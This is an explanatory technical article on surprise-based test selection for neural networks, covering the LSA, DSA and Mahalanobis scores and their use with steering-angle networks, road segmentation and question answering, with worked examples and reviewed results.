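# Surprise-based test selection in driving, segmentation and question answering

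## How surprise scores work, and what they assume about the output

Surprise-based test selection is a way to choose which inputs to label when testing a neural network. A tester runs the trained network on new, unlabelled inputs and computes a surprise score for each, which measures how far the network's internal activity on that input is from its activity on the training data. People then label the highest-scoring inputs first. The technique relies on the assumption that a network makes most of its mistakes on inputs unlike those in its training data. Researchers developed it mainly on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and then applied it to networks that predict steering angles, label each pixel of a road scene or answer questions about a passage of text.

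### The labelling problem

Unlabelled inputs cost almost nothing to collect, but labelling them usually takes a person's time. A deployed product collects inputs all day, and *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes how they soon exceed what any team can process by hand. To check a question-answering system on a new question, someone has to read the passage and the question and then judge the answer. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Question Answering* (Kim and Yoo) notes that testers almost never have any other check. Pixel-by-pixel labels for driving video cost even more. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020), a case study at the carmaker Hyundai, uses a commercial labelling service's public prices to estimate that labelling one second of video costs roughly 300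 to 600 US dollars.

Testers therefore work to a labelling budget. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, formally define the usual goal as choosing a fixed number of inputs from the unlabelled pool on which the model's accuracy is as low as possible. A tester who wants to estimate overall accuracy needs a different selection, because a sample full of hard cases makes the model look worse than it is. To decide how many inputs to label, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStop*, assign a cost *c* to each label and a value *v* to each fault, and stop labelling once the estimated rate of new faults per label drops below *c*/*v*. If a label costs 1 dollar and a fault is worth 20 dollars, the tester stops when the estimated rate falls below one new fault per twenty labels. In their experiments, this rule found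 65–84% of the faults with 9–31% of the labelling budget.

Test selection depends on a good guess about where the model fails, made before anyone labels the inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed using surprise to make that guess in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, a 2018 preprint published at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2019. Earlier measures such as neuron coverage counted how many neurons a set of tests pushed above a threshold, much as testers of ordinary software count the lines of code that their tests execute. Such counts describe a whole test set but barely distinguish one input from another. Kim, Feldt and Yoo's measure, Surprise Adequacy (SA), gives each input its own score.

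Surprise scores were first meant for building a varied test set of inputs that are surprising up to a point. A photograph of a traffic sign would get an extremely high surprise score from a classifier of animal pictures, but it would be a useless test. A tester who labels from the top of the ranking down sets no upper limit on surprise, and may spend part of the labelling budget on useless inputs.

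### Activation traces and the reference set

Each neuron in a network produces a number when the network processes an input. The activation trace is the list of those numbers for a chosen group of neurons, normally all the neurons of one layer. A layer of 100 neurons gives a trace of 100 numbers for any input, so each input becomes a point in 100-dimensional space.

The tester first records the traces of the training inputs. These inputs form the reference set, and their traces define what counts as familiar. Scoring a new input then takes only one run through the network and one comparison with the stored traces, without knowing the right answer.

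The reference set can be much smaller than the full training set. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), a longer journal version of the original work, found that scores computed from a tenth of the training data stayed very close to the full ones and were about five times as fast to compute. Choosing the layer is harder. When the same paper used surprise to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones (images with small alterations designed to fool the network), the deepest layer worked best in only 17 of 57 cases, even though deeper layers represent more abstract features of an image and might be expected to do better. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) describes a case where using a different layer of the same model lowered detection from 0.99 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect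 and 0.5 is chance. It also found that results can depend heavily on randomness in training, so two copies of a network trained on the same data may behave differently under the same test.

### Three formulas

The literature has three main ways to turn a trace into a score. Below, $a(x)$ is the activation trace of an input $x$, and $T$ is the reference set, which contains $|T|$ inputs.

Likelihood-based surprise (LSA) measures how thinly the reference traces are spread around the new one:

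$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i\in T}K_H\big(a(x)-a(x_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log\hat f(x)$$

Here $x_i$ runs over the inputs in the reference set. $K_H$ is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that is largest when two traces coincide and shrinks as they move apart. The bandwidth matrix $H$ sets the width of the bell. The average of these kernels, $\hat f(x)$, estimates the density of reference traces at the new trace. The minus sign and the logarithm turn low density into high surprise. For example, a density of 0.1 gives a score of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1, so LSA is sometimes negative. This doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on the order of the scores.

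LSA is slow because it sums over the whole reference set for every new input. To reduce the computation, Kim and colleagues leave out neurons whose values hardly vary across the training data.

Distance-based surprise (DSA) compares two distances:

$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert a(x)-a(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert a(x_a)-a(x_b)\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Among the reference inputs that the network puts in the same class as the new input $x$, $x_a$ is the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x$. Among the reference inputs in all other classes, $x_b$ is the one whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$. The distance in the denominator is measured from $x_a$, not from $x$. If the trace of $x_a$ is 4 units from the nearest trace of another class, a new trace 2 units from that of $x_a$ scores 0.5, and one 6 units away scores 1.5.

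Mahalanobis surprise (MDSA) replaces the individual reference traces with a summary of them:

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x)=\sqrt{\big(a(x)-\mu\big)^{\top}S^{-1}\big(a(x)-\mu\big)}$$

The vector $\mu$ is the mean of the reference traces. The matrix $S$ is their covariance, which describes how much each neuron's value varies and how pairs of neurons vary together. The matrix $S^{-1}$ is the inverse of $S$, and $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. The result is the distance from the mean of the reference traces, measured in units of their spread.

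An example with two neurons shows the effect of the inverse. Suppose the neurons vary independently around a mean of (0, 0), the first with variance 4 and the second with variance 1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in straight-line distance, but the formula gives $\sqrt{2^2/4}=1$ for the first point and $\sqrt{2^2/1}=2$ for the second. The second point is twice as surprising because a deviation of 2 is routine for the first neuron but unusual for the second.

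The MDSA formula in the 2023 journal article has $S$ where $S^{-1}$ belongs. Implemented as printed, it would give the two points scores of 4 and 2, reversing their ranking. Kim and colleagues give the correct form in the Hyundai paper.

MDSA is also the fastest of the three. Once the tester has computed the mean and the inverse covariance, the time needed to score a new trace no longer depends on the size of the reference set. Weiss and Tonella found that MDSA took 60 seconds on average to rank a test set from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while LSA took 152 seconds and DSA took 1,060.

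### Why classifiers need a score for each class

For a classifier, testers usually compare a new trace only with those of reference inputs that the network gives the same label. For example, if the network reads a badly written 4 as a 9, the trace may look familiar against the whole training set because it lies close to the traces of other 4s. It stands out when compared only with the 9s, which exposes the mistake. The comparison uses the network's own prediction, which is already available, because the tester does not yet have the true label.

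MDSA is also computed class by class because a single mean and covariance describe two separate clusters poorly. Suppose one class has its traces around (−6, 0), another has as many around (6, 0), and the variance within each class is 1. The overall mean is (0, 0), so a new trace there would score zero, the lowest possible score, although no training trace is near it. Measured against either class alone, it would score 6. Traces from real image classifiers do look something like this. In *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, Kim and Yoo plotted the traces of one such classifier and found a distinct cluster for each class.

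LSA and MDSA still work without classes, though less precisely. DSA needs classes because it looks for $x_a$ in the same class and $x_b$ in another class. Dropping the distance in the denominator and keeping the one in the numerator would not solve this because, as Kim and colleagues argue, a trace can be far from one training trace and still be in a crowded region. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a replication study on language models for code, still defines LSA and MDSA relative to the predicted class.

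Classifiers offer the best conditions for the underlying assumption. In the 2023 experiments, their accuracy fell as more surprising images entered the test set, which is consistent with the assumption. One exception was a type of adversarial image made from MNIST digits, which had lower LSA values than the ordinary test images when LSA was computed from the deepest hidden layer. A tester working down the ranking would therefore have reached the ordinary images first.

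The more serious difficulty is that methods requiring less computation do better. Weiss and Tonella compared surprise with DeepGini, a score that needs only the probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes. It is one minus the sum of their squares, so it is high when the network spreads probability across several classes. They measured how early each ranking places the misclassified inputs, on a scale where a random order scores about 50%. On the ordinary MNIST test set, DSA scored 92.5% and DeepGini 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DSA scored 61.2%, DeepGini 70.9%, and LSA 49.8%, no better than a random order. In their main results, DeepGini beat every surprise score on all eight test sets. But DeepGini requires class probabilities, which a network that outputs a steering angle doesn't produce, so surprise has fewer alternatives there. Segmentation networks do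 compute class probabilities for each pixel, so DeepGini can still be used with them.

### What other outputs lack

Four properties of image classifiers make surprise scores convenient to use, and driving, segmentation and question answering each lack at least one of them. A classifier gives one output per input. Its traces all have the same length, since software can rescale any image to a fixed size. Its output is a class, which supplies a group of reference traces for comparison. Once a person has labelled the input, the output is either right or wrong, so "fault" has a clear meaning.

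| Task | One output? | One fixed-length trace? | A class to compare within? | A right-or-wrong verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering angle | Yes | Yes | No | No, only a size of error |
| Road segmentation | No, one label per pixel | Per pixel, not per image | Per pixel, not per image | Per pixel, not per image |
| Question answering | No, a span of words | No, it grows with the text | No | Yes, but a strict one |

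Steering is the task most similar to classification. The network takes a camera image and returns a single number, and its traces have a fixed length, but it has no classes, so DSA cannot be used. It also has no natural boundary between right and wrong predictions. The usual measure, mean squared error (MSE), averages the squared differences between predicted and true values over the whole test set, so it does not show which frames to count as failures. Zhang and colleagues count a steering prediction as wrong when its error exceeds a threshold. Since no single threshold is obviously correct, they average the count over thresholds from 0 to 25 degrees in steps of 2.5.

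In segmentation the network classifies every pixel as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on. Each pixel's class is either right or wrong, so the method carries over almost unchanged at the pixel level. But people label whole images, so the tester needs an aggregation rule that combines thousands of pixel scores into one score per image. Segmentation quality is also a matter of degree. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and it runs from 0 to 1. If a predicted vehicle and the real one each cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Whether 0.67 is a fault again depends on the threshold the engineers set.

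Question answering does not meet the most basic requirement of all three formulas, that traces have the same length. The models considered here select a span of a given passage as the answer, and they compute one vector for each word of the passage. A 50-word passage therefore yields 50 vectors, and a 200-word passage yields 200. The answers also don't fall into classes within which traces could be compared.

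In question answering, the model's output can be scored against reference answers. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind the Stanford dataset that much of this work relies on, gives an example in which one person answers "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match counts this as a miss, while F1 is 0.67. When people's answers were graded against other people's, they scored 86.8% on F1 and 77.0% on exact match, and the mismatches came mostly from inessential extra words. A tester who treats every missed exact match as a fault will therefore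 count some answers that any reader would accept.

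## Steering angles: surprise without classes

In the 2019 paper that introduced the method, Kim and colleagues tested surprise on two steering networks and two image classifiers. The 2023 journal version keeps both steering networks. The steering networks use data from the Udacity self-driving car challenge, a public competition to predict steering wheel angle from camera images. Kim and colleagues report 101,396 training images and 5,614 test images.

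Dave-2, designed by the chip maker Nvidia, has nine layers. Five are convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the image. Chauffeur, an entry in the challenge, combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one, which carries information from frame to frame. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) report in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that Chauffeur predicts each angle from the previous 100 images.

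Kim and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.09 for Dave-2 and 0.10 for Chauffeur, but these figures are hard to interpret. Ul Haq and colleagues also ran Chauffeur on the 5,614 test images and found a root mean squared error of 0.092, or about 2.3 degrees, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. On that scale, a mean squared error of 0.10 would correspond to a root mean squared error of 0.32, or about 8 degrees. Either the two groups used different scales, or the 0.10 is a mislabeled root mean squared error.

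The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. Its images are consecutive frames from one video, recorded at 20 frames per second, so they cover less than five minutes of driving, all of it in sunshine. Neighbouring frames look almost the same and should get similar surprise scores, so a tester who labels the 100 most surprising frames may be labelling many near-identical images from the same few seconds of driving.

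### One reference distribution for all driving

Because a steering network doesn't predict a class, Kim and colleagues compare each new frame with the whole reference set and use only LSA and MDSA. They take the traces from one convolutional layer in each network. In Dave-2 this layer is block1_conv2, which, judging by its name, is an early one.

The scores are meaningful only within one network and layer. In the 2023 settings, the LSA values of interest run from 0 to 80 for Dave-2 and from −70 to 0 for Chauffeur, so an LSA of 0 is at the familiar end of the range for Dave-2 but at the surprising end for Chauffeur.

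Putting all driving into one distribution has a drawback, as a small example can show. Suppose 95% of the training frames show straight road and 5% show sharp bends. One neuron responds to curvature, and its values centre on 0 for straight road and 10 for bends, with a variance of 1 within each group. A second neuron responds to the contrast of the lane markings, and its values centre on 0 with a variance of 1 on both kinds of road. Across all frames, the curvature neuron has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 5.75.

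A typical bend has the trace (10, 0), and its MDSA is $\sqrt{9.5^2/5.75}\approx 4.0$. A straight road in heavy glare has the trace (0, −3), and its MDSA is $\sqrt{0.5^2/5.75+3^2}\approx 3.0$, so the tester labels the bend first. But the network steers wrongly because of the glare, and it may well have learned bends, which make up 5% of the training set, or about 5,000 frames. If the tester compared bends only with bends and straight roads only with straight roads, the bend would score 0 and the glare 3.

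LSA can avoid this mistake because it responds to how many reference traces lie nearby, and the bend has thousands of neighbours. Whether it does depends on the kernel's width. Kim and colleagues set the width with Scott's rule, a standard formula that multiplies the traces' spread by $n^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of reference traces and $d$ the number of neurons. With 101,396 traces and the two neurons above, this factor is 0.15, so the kernel is narrow and LSA ranks the glare first. Adding 98 neurons that vary independently and do not distinguish the two frames raises the factor to 0.90. The kernel is then almost as wide as the full spread of the traces, and LSA ranks the bend first again.

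A tester could restore some of the lost precision by sorting the reference frames into bands of predicted steering angle and comparing each new frame only with the reference frames in its band. In the example, this would separate the bends from the straight road. The boundaries between bands would be arbitrary, though, and neither paper tests this method.

### What the two papers measured

Some of the driving evidence comes from inspecting altered camera images by eye. Kim and colleagues altered the images with two existing tools. They used DeepTest for Chauffeur, which shifts, scales, shears, rotates and blurs images and changes their contrast and brightness. For Dave-2 they used DeepXplore, which changes the lighting or covers parts of the image with black rectangles. They then picked out altered images with low, medium and high surprise and found that the more surprising ones were harder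 for a person to make out.

This shows that the scores respond to distortion, but not that the network steers worse on images with higher scores. In the 2023 article, Kim and colleagues point out that some high-scoring Dave-2 images are barely distorted but have a brownish tinge that is rare in the training data. Colour may matter very little for steering. When Ul Haq and colleagues turned the Udacity test images to monochrome, the predictions of Chauffeur and two other steering networks changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average. They did not test Dave-2, so the comparison is indirect, but an unusual tint could plausibly make an image surprising without affecting the output.

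Kim and colleagues also measured surprise coverage by dividing a range of scores into 1,000 equal intervals and calculating the share that contained at least one image. For Dave-2, adding 2,100 altered images to the original test set raised coverage from 38.8% to 61.0% with LSA and from 45.2% to 73.5% with MDSA. For Chauffeur, adding 3,000 altered images raised it from 47.2% to 55.8% with LSA and from 49.5% to 57.7% with MDSA. The altered images therefore filled intervals that the originals had not. But adding images can never lower coverage, and the experiment did not compare these gains with those from adding the same number of ordinary frames.

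The 2023 article compares how LSA and MDSA rank the same images, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.73 for Dave-2 and 0.88 for Chauffeur. Because MDSA took 0.08 seconds on Dave-2 and LSA took 68 seconds, Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use. With a correlation of 0.73, however, the two methods can still rank different frames highest, which matters to a tester whose budget covers only the top-ranked frames.

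As with the image classifiers, a random tenth of the training data was enough. The resulting ranking had a correlation with the ranking from the full training data of 0.92 for LSA and 0.99 for MDSA on Dave-2, and 0.97 and 1.00 on Chauffeur. Video makes this result easier to get because, at 20 frames per second, a random tenth still contains about two frames from every second of driving and so loses few scenes. Even a perfectly stable ranking could be unrelated to the network's mistakes.

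Only one driving experiment, on retraining, measures steering error. Kim and colleagues drew 100 altered images from each of four surprise ranges: the lowest quarter, the lower half, the lower three quarters and the full range. They trained Dave-2 for five more passes over each sample, repeated this 20 times, and measured the error on all the altered images of that type. They expected the wider ranges to give better results because they contain more varied images. They left out Chauffeur because they could not resume its training.

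The table gives the mean squared errors for samples chosen by LSA. Lower is better.

| Altered images | Version | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 2019 | 0.4212 | 0.0586 | 0.0540 | 0.0554 | 0.0553 |
| One black rectangle | 2023 | 0.1520 | 0.0708 | 0.0804 | 0.0759 | 0.0589 |
| Several black rectangles | 2019 | 0.0964 | 0.0539 | 0.0562 | 0.0544 | 0.0561 |
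| Several black rectangles | 2023 | 0.1290 | 0.0649 | 0.0623 | 0.0615 | 0.0600 |
| Changed lighting | 2019 | 0.3822 | 0.0573 | 0.0560 | 0.0570 | 0.0601 |
| Changed lighting | 2023 | 0.2490 | 0.0763 | 0.0668 | 0.0616 | 0.0602 |

In the 2023 results, the full range is best for every type of alteration, including when MDSA is used to choose the samples. In the 2019 results, it is never best, and it is the worst of the four for changed lighting. Most of the improvement came from retraining on altered images from any range. For changed lighting in 2023, the least surprising quarter cut the error from 0.2490 to 0.0763, while the full range cut it to 0.0602. The reported errors are probably too low, since the test images included the 100 used for retraining. Kim and colleagues found no consistent pattern across all their experiments, and now caution that surprise alone is probably not enough to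 guide retraining.

Test selection needs a different kind of evidence, showing that among ordinary, unaltered frames, the more surprising ones have larger steering errors. Both papers report such evidence for image classifiers, but neither gives a plot or correlation showing it for Dave-2 or Chauffeur. This would have been easy to check, because the Udacity data include the human driver's steering angle for every frame.

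Those recorded angles also weaken the case for using surprise here to reduce labelling. When a person drives, the car records a label for every frame automatically, so the tester can compute the error on all of them. Choosing inputs is more useful when the network is steering, in a simulator or on a test track, because each run takes time. The tester then needs to know which situations will make the car leave its lane.

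### Small errors and unsafe drives

In an offline test, the network predicts steering angles for recorded frames, and its errors don't affect the next frame because a human was driving. When the network steers the car itself, in an online or closed-loop test, each error changes the car's position and therefore the next image.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online testing for Chauffeur and two other Udacity networks, Autumn and Komanda. They used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, to generate 90 scenarios that varied the road, the weather, the vehicles and the surroundings. In the offline test, they ran each network on a scenario's images and calculated the average steering error. In the online test, they let the network drive and measured how far the car moved from the centre of its lane.

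A drive counted as unsafe if the car went about a metre or more off centre. The matching limit for the offline test was based on an assumed speed of 30 km/h and reaction time of 2.7 seconds. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and a steering error of about 2.5 degrees takes it roughly a metre to the side. A network therefore passed the offline test if its average error was below 2.5 degrees.

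Chauffeur passed offline in 75 of the 90 scenarios, but it drove unsafely in 57 of those 75. It also drove unsafely in all 15 scenarios where it failed offline. The two tests disagreed in 63.3% of scenarios for Chauffeur, 45.5% for Autumn and 60.0% for Komanda. In nearly every disagreement, the offline error was small but the drive was unsafe. In one scenario the error stayed below 1 degree on every frame, but these small errors accumulated until the car was more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

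The exact percentages depend on how hard the test was. The networks were trained on real footage, the scenarios included rain, snow and fog, and every network drove unsafely in at least 72 of the 90. With so many unsafe drives, any offline test that passed most scenarios was bound to disagree often with the driving results. However, the rank correlation between average error and distance from the centre does not depend on the two limits, and was below 0.5 for all three networks.

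Simulating one scenario could take up to half an hour, so Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for rules, based on features such as road shape and weather, for when the faster offline test would be good enough. No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

Even a perfect ranking of frames by steering error would miss many dangerous situations, because 57 of Chauffeur's 72 unsafe drives had a small average error. A surprise score might still flag some of these drives. As the car drifts, the camera records the road from positions that a careful human driver rarely took, and these views may be unfamiliar even while each steering error is small. Only an experiment in which the network drives could show whether this happens early enough to be useful.

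### Predicting failures during a drive

Researchers have run such experiments with other scores. The best-known tool, SelfOracle, comes from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns from the same images as the driving network, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. *MarMot* (2023), a paper on a rival tool, explains that the driving network may be unreliable on such images. The assumption is the same as for surprise, but SelfOracle uses only the camera image, not what happens inside the driving network.

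In simulated drives, SelfOracle's scores showed signs of trouble up to about 6 seconds before the car misbehaved. The paper cautions that the disturbances on its test tracks grew gradually by design, which gave the tool more warning than a sudden change would.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) later tested several predictors on Dave-2 itself, using 265 failures in Udacity's driving simulator. Some drives took place at night or in severe weather, and others in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group took place in sunny weather with a faulty driving network, for example one that was inadequately trained. For each predictor, the researchers set an alarm threshold from normal driving and checked whether an alarm came in the last one, two or three seconds before a failure.

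Two of the predictors measure uncertainty in the steering output. A deep ensemble is several copies of the network, each trained from a different random start, and its score is how much their steering angles differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network many times with random neurons switched off. Grewal and colleagues compared both with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions the driving network attends to.

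They summarised the results with an F3 score, which combines recall (the share of failures the predictor caught) with precision (the share of alarms that were right) and gives far more weight to recall. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the three warning times.

| Predictor | Night or severe weather | Milder weather | Faulty network, sunny | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
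| Ensemble of 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

SelfOracle's performance varies widely across conditions, which the averages don't show. In severe conditions, where the images look very different from the sunny training data, it beats the five-network ensemble. When the scene is familiar and the fault lies in the network, it drops to 57, the lowest score in that column. All the figures are somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues report each predictor at its best threshold. The researchers trained new copies of Dave-2 for the ensembles and scored images recorded in earlier simulations, so the ensembles did not do the driving.

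Grewal and colleagues did not test any surprise score. Surprise is measured from activity inside the driving network, so it might detect faults that SelfOracle cannot. But if a badly trained network reacts in the same wrong way to the training images and to the road ahead, the reference set already contains the fault, and the new trace will resemble those in the set. Saving computation is also not a strong reason to choose surprise here. An ensemble needs extra training, but the five-network version took only 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor.

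*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores the hidden activations of a driving model with a close relative of LSA. It compresses the model's internal features, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training features, and uses the negative log-likelihood of a new frame as its novelty score. The paper states that this score measures how unusual the frame is, not the probability of failure. It warns that the score can miss a failure whose internal pattern is common in the training data, the same weakness that a faulty network exposes.

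The audit also includes two tests that the steering papers lack. One trains a classifier on hidden features from frames with known failures, to check whether the features contain information about failure that novelty does not capture. The other adds hidden features to a strong predictor that does not use them and measures the improvement on the same frames. One of the tested models, LaneSegNet, maps lanes and does not steer. A frame can count as a failure for this model when the predicted lanes are, on average, more than half a metre from the true ones. The same design would work for Dave-2, with failure defined by steering error or distance from the lane centre.

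A single frame's trace also contains little information about errors that build up over time. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) keeps the Mahalanobis distance but applies it to a summary of the last 100 time steps. The summary describes how smooth the steering has been, how closely changes in steering match changes in what the model perceives, and how uncertain a second model is when it predicts what comes next. The score is meant to rise with any departure from normal driving, so it could respond to a slow drift in which each frame looks ordinary.

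## Segmentation: from pixel features to an image score

To use surprise on a segmentation network, a tester needs a trace for every pixel and a rule for combining the pixel scores into one score per image. Kim and colleagues developed both in the 2020 case study at Hyundai. Their network segments fisheye camera footage into classes such as road, vehicles, white lanes and painted arrows.

### Giving every pixel a trace

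The Hyundai network takes an image 512 pixels wide and 336 high but classifies on a coarser grid, 64 cells wide and 42 high. For each of the 2,688 cells, the deepest feature layer produces a feature vector. The next layer turns each vector into class probabilities, and the last layer enlarges this grid of probabilities to 512 by 336. Each of the 172,032 output pixels then gets the class with the highest probability.

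To build a reference set for each class, the tester needs a trace and a label for the same pixel. People label the training images at full size, so there are 172,032 labels but only 2,688 feature vectors. Each vector corresponds to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, which may contain both road and the edge of a car. Kim and colleagues therefore added a layer that applies the network's own enlargement algorithm to the feature vectors, and recorded its output. Every pixel then has its own vector, which serves as its activation trace.

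The enlarged traces contain no more information than the original 2,688. Near a border between two classes, a pixel's trace can point to a different class from the one the network predicts, because the network classifies the cells before it enlarges the result. Suppose the enlargement interpolates linearly and a pixel lies three quarters of the way from cell A to cell B. Road's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is 8 higher than vehicle's in cell A and 2 lower in cell B. Interpolating the features gives road a lead of 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, so the trace looks like road. Interpolating the probabilities of road, 0.9997 and 0.12, gives 0.34, so the network labels the pixel as vehicle. This can happen only between cells with different predicted classes, but lane markings and distant cars are so small on this grid that much of their area is near a border.

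### From training pixels to a class score

Kim and colleagues built the reference set from 10,000 of the 16,549 training images, chosen at random. These contain about 1.7 billion pixels, too many to process, so they sampled 100 pixels of each class from each image. (The paper gives the size of an image as "over 17K pixels", apparently with a digit missing.) This gave a million traces for a class that appears in every image and 265,000 for the rarest class. From 10,000 traces per class, they estimated a density for LSA, or a mean and covariance for MDSA.

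Every image contributes the same number of pixels per class, so a small, distant car counts as much as a lorry that fills half the frame. Otherwise, large, close vehicles would dominate the reference set for vehicles.

Kim and colleagues group the reference traces by human-drawn labels but group a new image's pixels by predicted class. They sample 1,000 pixels from each predicted class, compare each pixel with the reference traces of that class, and take the mean as the image's score for that class. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which looks for abnormal tissue in microscope images, also measures distance only to the predicted class, whereas the method it adapts used the distance to the nearest class.

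The network treats white, blue and yellow lanes as separate classes because they look different, but the engineers want one score for lanes. To combine the classes in a group like this, Kim and colleagues first standardise each class score by subtracting that class's average and dividing by its standard deviation. They then take the mean over the group's classes that appear in the image. For example, white lanes might score 10 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and yellow lanes 20 with a standard deviation of 5. An image with a white-lane score of 14 and a yellow-lane score of 20 would then get standardised scores of 2 and 0, and a group score of 1.

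Standardising stops the class with the larger raw scores from dominating, but it also removes real differences between classes. If the network segments blue lanes badly in nearly every image, their raw scores may all be high. But a typical blue lane still gets a standardised score of 0, the same as a typical white lane that the network segments well.

### The cost of scoring

MDSA is much faster to compute than LSA. Kim and colleagues' LSA code processes about 249 pixels per second, while their MDSA code processes 54,980. An image with five predicted classes requires 5,000 pixel scores, which take 20 seconds with LSA and 0.09 seconds with MDSA. At five classes per image, the 2,186 images in the first Hyundai test set would take about 12 hours with LSA and just over 3 minutes with MDSA.

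Part of the gap may come from the code. Weiss and colleagues later released an implementation of surprise that gives the same results as the original and cuts evaluation time by up to 97%. Even with a 97% cut, LSA would take 0.6 seconds per image here, more than six times as long as MDSA. Kim and colleagues lost little by choosing the faster formula, since the two formulas' rankings had a correlation above 0.98 in every class and class group.

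### What the mean hides

Suppose a tester samples 1,000 road pixels from each of two images. In image A, 980 pixels score 5 and 20 score 30. In image B, every pixel scores 6. The mean is 5.5 for A and 6 for B, so a tester who ranks images by the mean labels B first, even though A contains a small, very unusual patch. The 99th percentile, the score that 99% of the pixels do not exceed, is 30 for A and 6 for B, so ranking by it puts A first.

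| Aggregation rule | Image A | Image B | Labelled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.5 | 6 | B |
| 95th percentile | 5 | 6 | B |
| 99th percentile | 30 | 6 | A |
| Mean of the highest 5% | 15 | 6 | A |
| Maximum | 30 | 6 | A |

The percentile determines how large an unusual patch must be to affect the image score. The unusual pixels make up 2% of image A, so the 99th percentile reflects them but the 95th does not. If the road covers 50,000 pixels, an unusual patch of 300 is less than 1% of it, too small for even the 99th percentile to reflect. Averaging the highest 5% avoids this sharp cut-off, because a smaller patch still raises the score a little.

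The maximum depends on a single pixel, so noise and the blended traces along borders can distort it. It can also miss small patches when the tester scores only a sample of the pixels. In a road of 50,000 pixels, a patch of 50 is 0.1% of the area, and a random sample of 1,000 pixels misses it entirely about 37% of the time.

Whether the mean is a good choice depends on what the tester wants to find. IoU, like the mean, gives larger areas more weight. If the 20 unusual pixels in image A are the only wrong ones, the road still has an IoU of about 0.98. If the moderate surprise throughout image B reflects slightly misplaced edges everywhere, B may well have the lower IoU, and the mean ranks the two images correctly. But a tester looking for a pedestrian in the road cares about the small patch. Finding it barely affects an evaluation based on the IoU of whole classes, so good results with the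 mean in such an evaluation are weak evidence that it works for small objects.

Kim and colleagues call the mean a simplification for immediate industrial use and suggest that future work use the whole distribution of scores. Their software plays the video beside a heatmap of pixel scores and marks the pixels above a threshold, so engineers can spot a small hotspot that the mean can lose. But someone has to watch the footage, and a ranking is supposed to save people that time.

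### Vehicles the network misses

The mean is least reliable when the network misses an object completely. Suppose an image contains one vehicle of 1,200 pixels, and the network labels all of them as road. The IoU for vehicles is 0, the worst possible result, but the image has no vehicle score because the network predicted no vehicle pixels. A tester who ranks images by vehicle score therefore can't rank this one.

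The missed vehicle's pixels are scored as road. If the network labels 60,000 pixels as road, the vehicle accounts for 2% of them. If ordinary road scores 5 and the vehicle scores 30, the mean road score is 5.5, the same as in image A. An image of slightly unusual tarmac that scores 6 throughout ranks above this one. The road IoU is 0.98, so checking it would not raise suspicion either.

The ranking is more misleading when the network misses one vehicle but finds another in the same image. The image then has a vehicle score, but it describes only the vehicle that the network found. If that vehicle looks ordinary, the score is low and the tester may leave the image unlabelled. The opposite error, labelling a shadow as a vehicle, is easier to catch because the tester compares the shadow's pixels with those of real vehicles, and the shadow may well stand out.

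A percentile or maximum of the road scores could reveal the missed vehicle if its traces differ from those of real road, which is far from certain. Kim and colleagues take the traces from the layer just before classification, where a missed vehicle's features must resemble road closely enough for the network to label it road. The features could still be unusual in ways that don't affect the label, and MDSA would detect that. But if the network represents a grey van in fog almost exactly as it represents grey tarmac, the van's pixel scores will all be low and no aggregation rule can reveal it.

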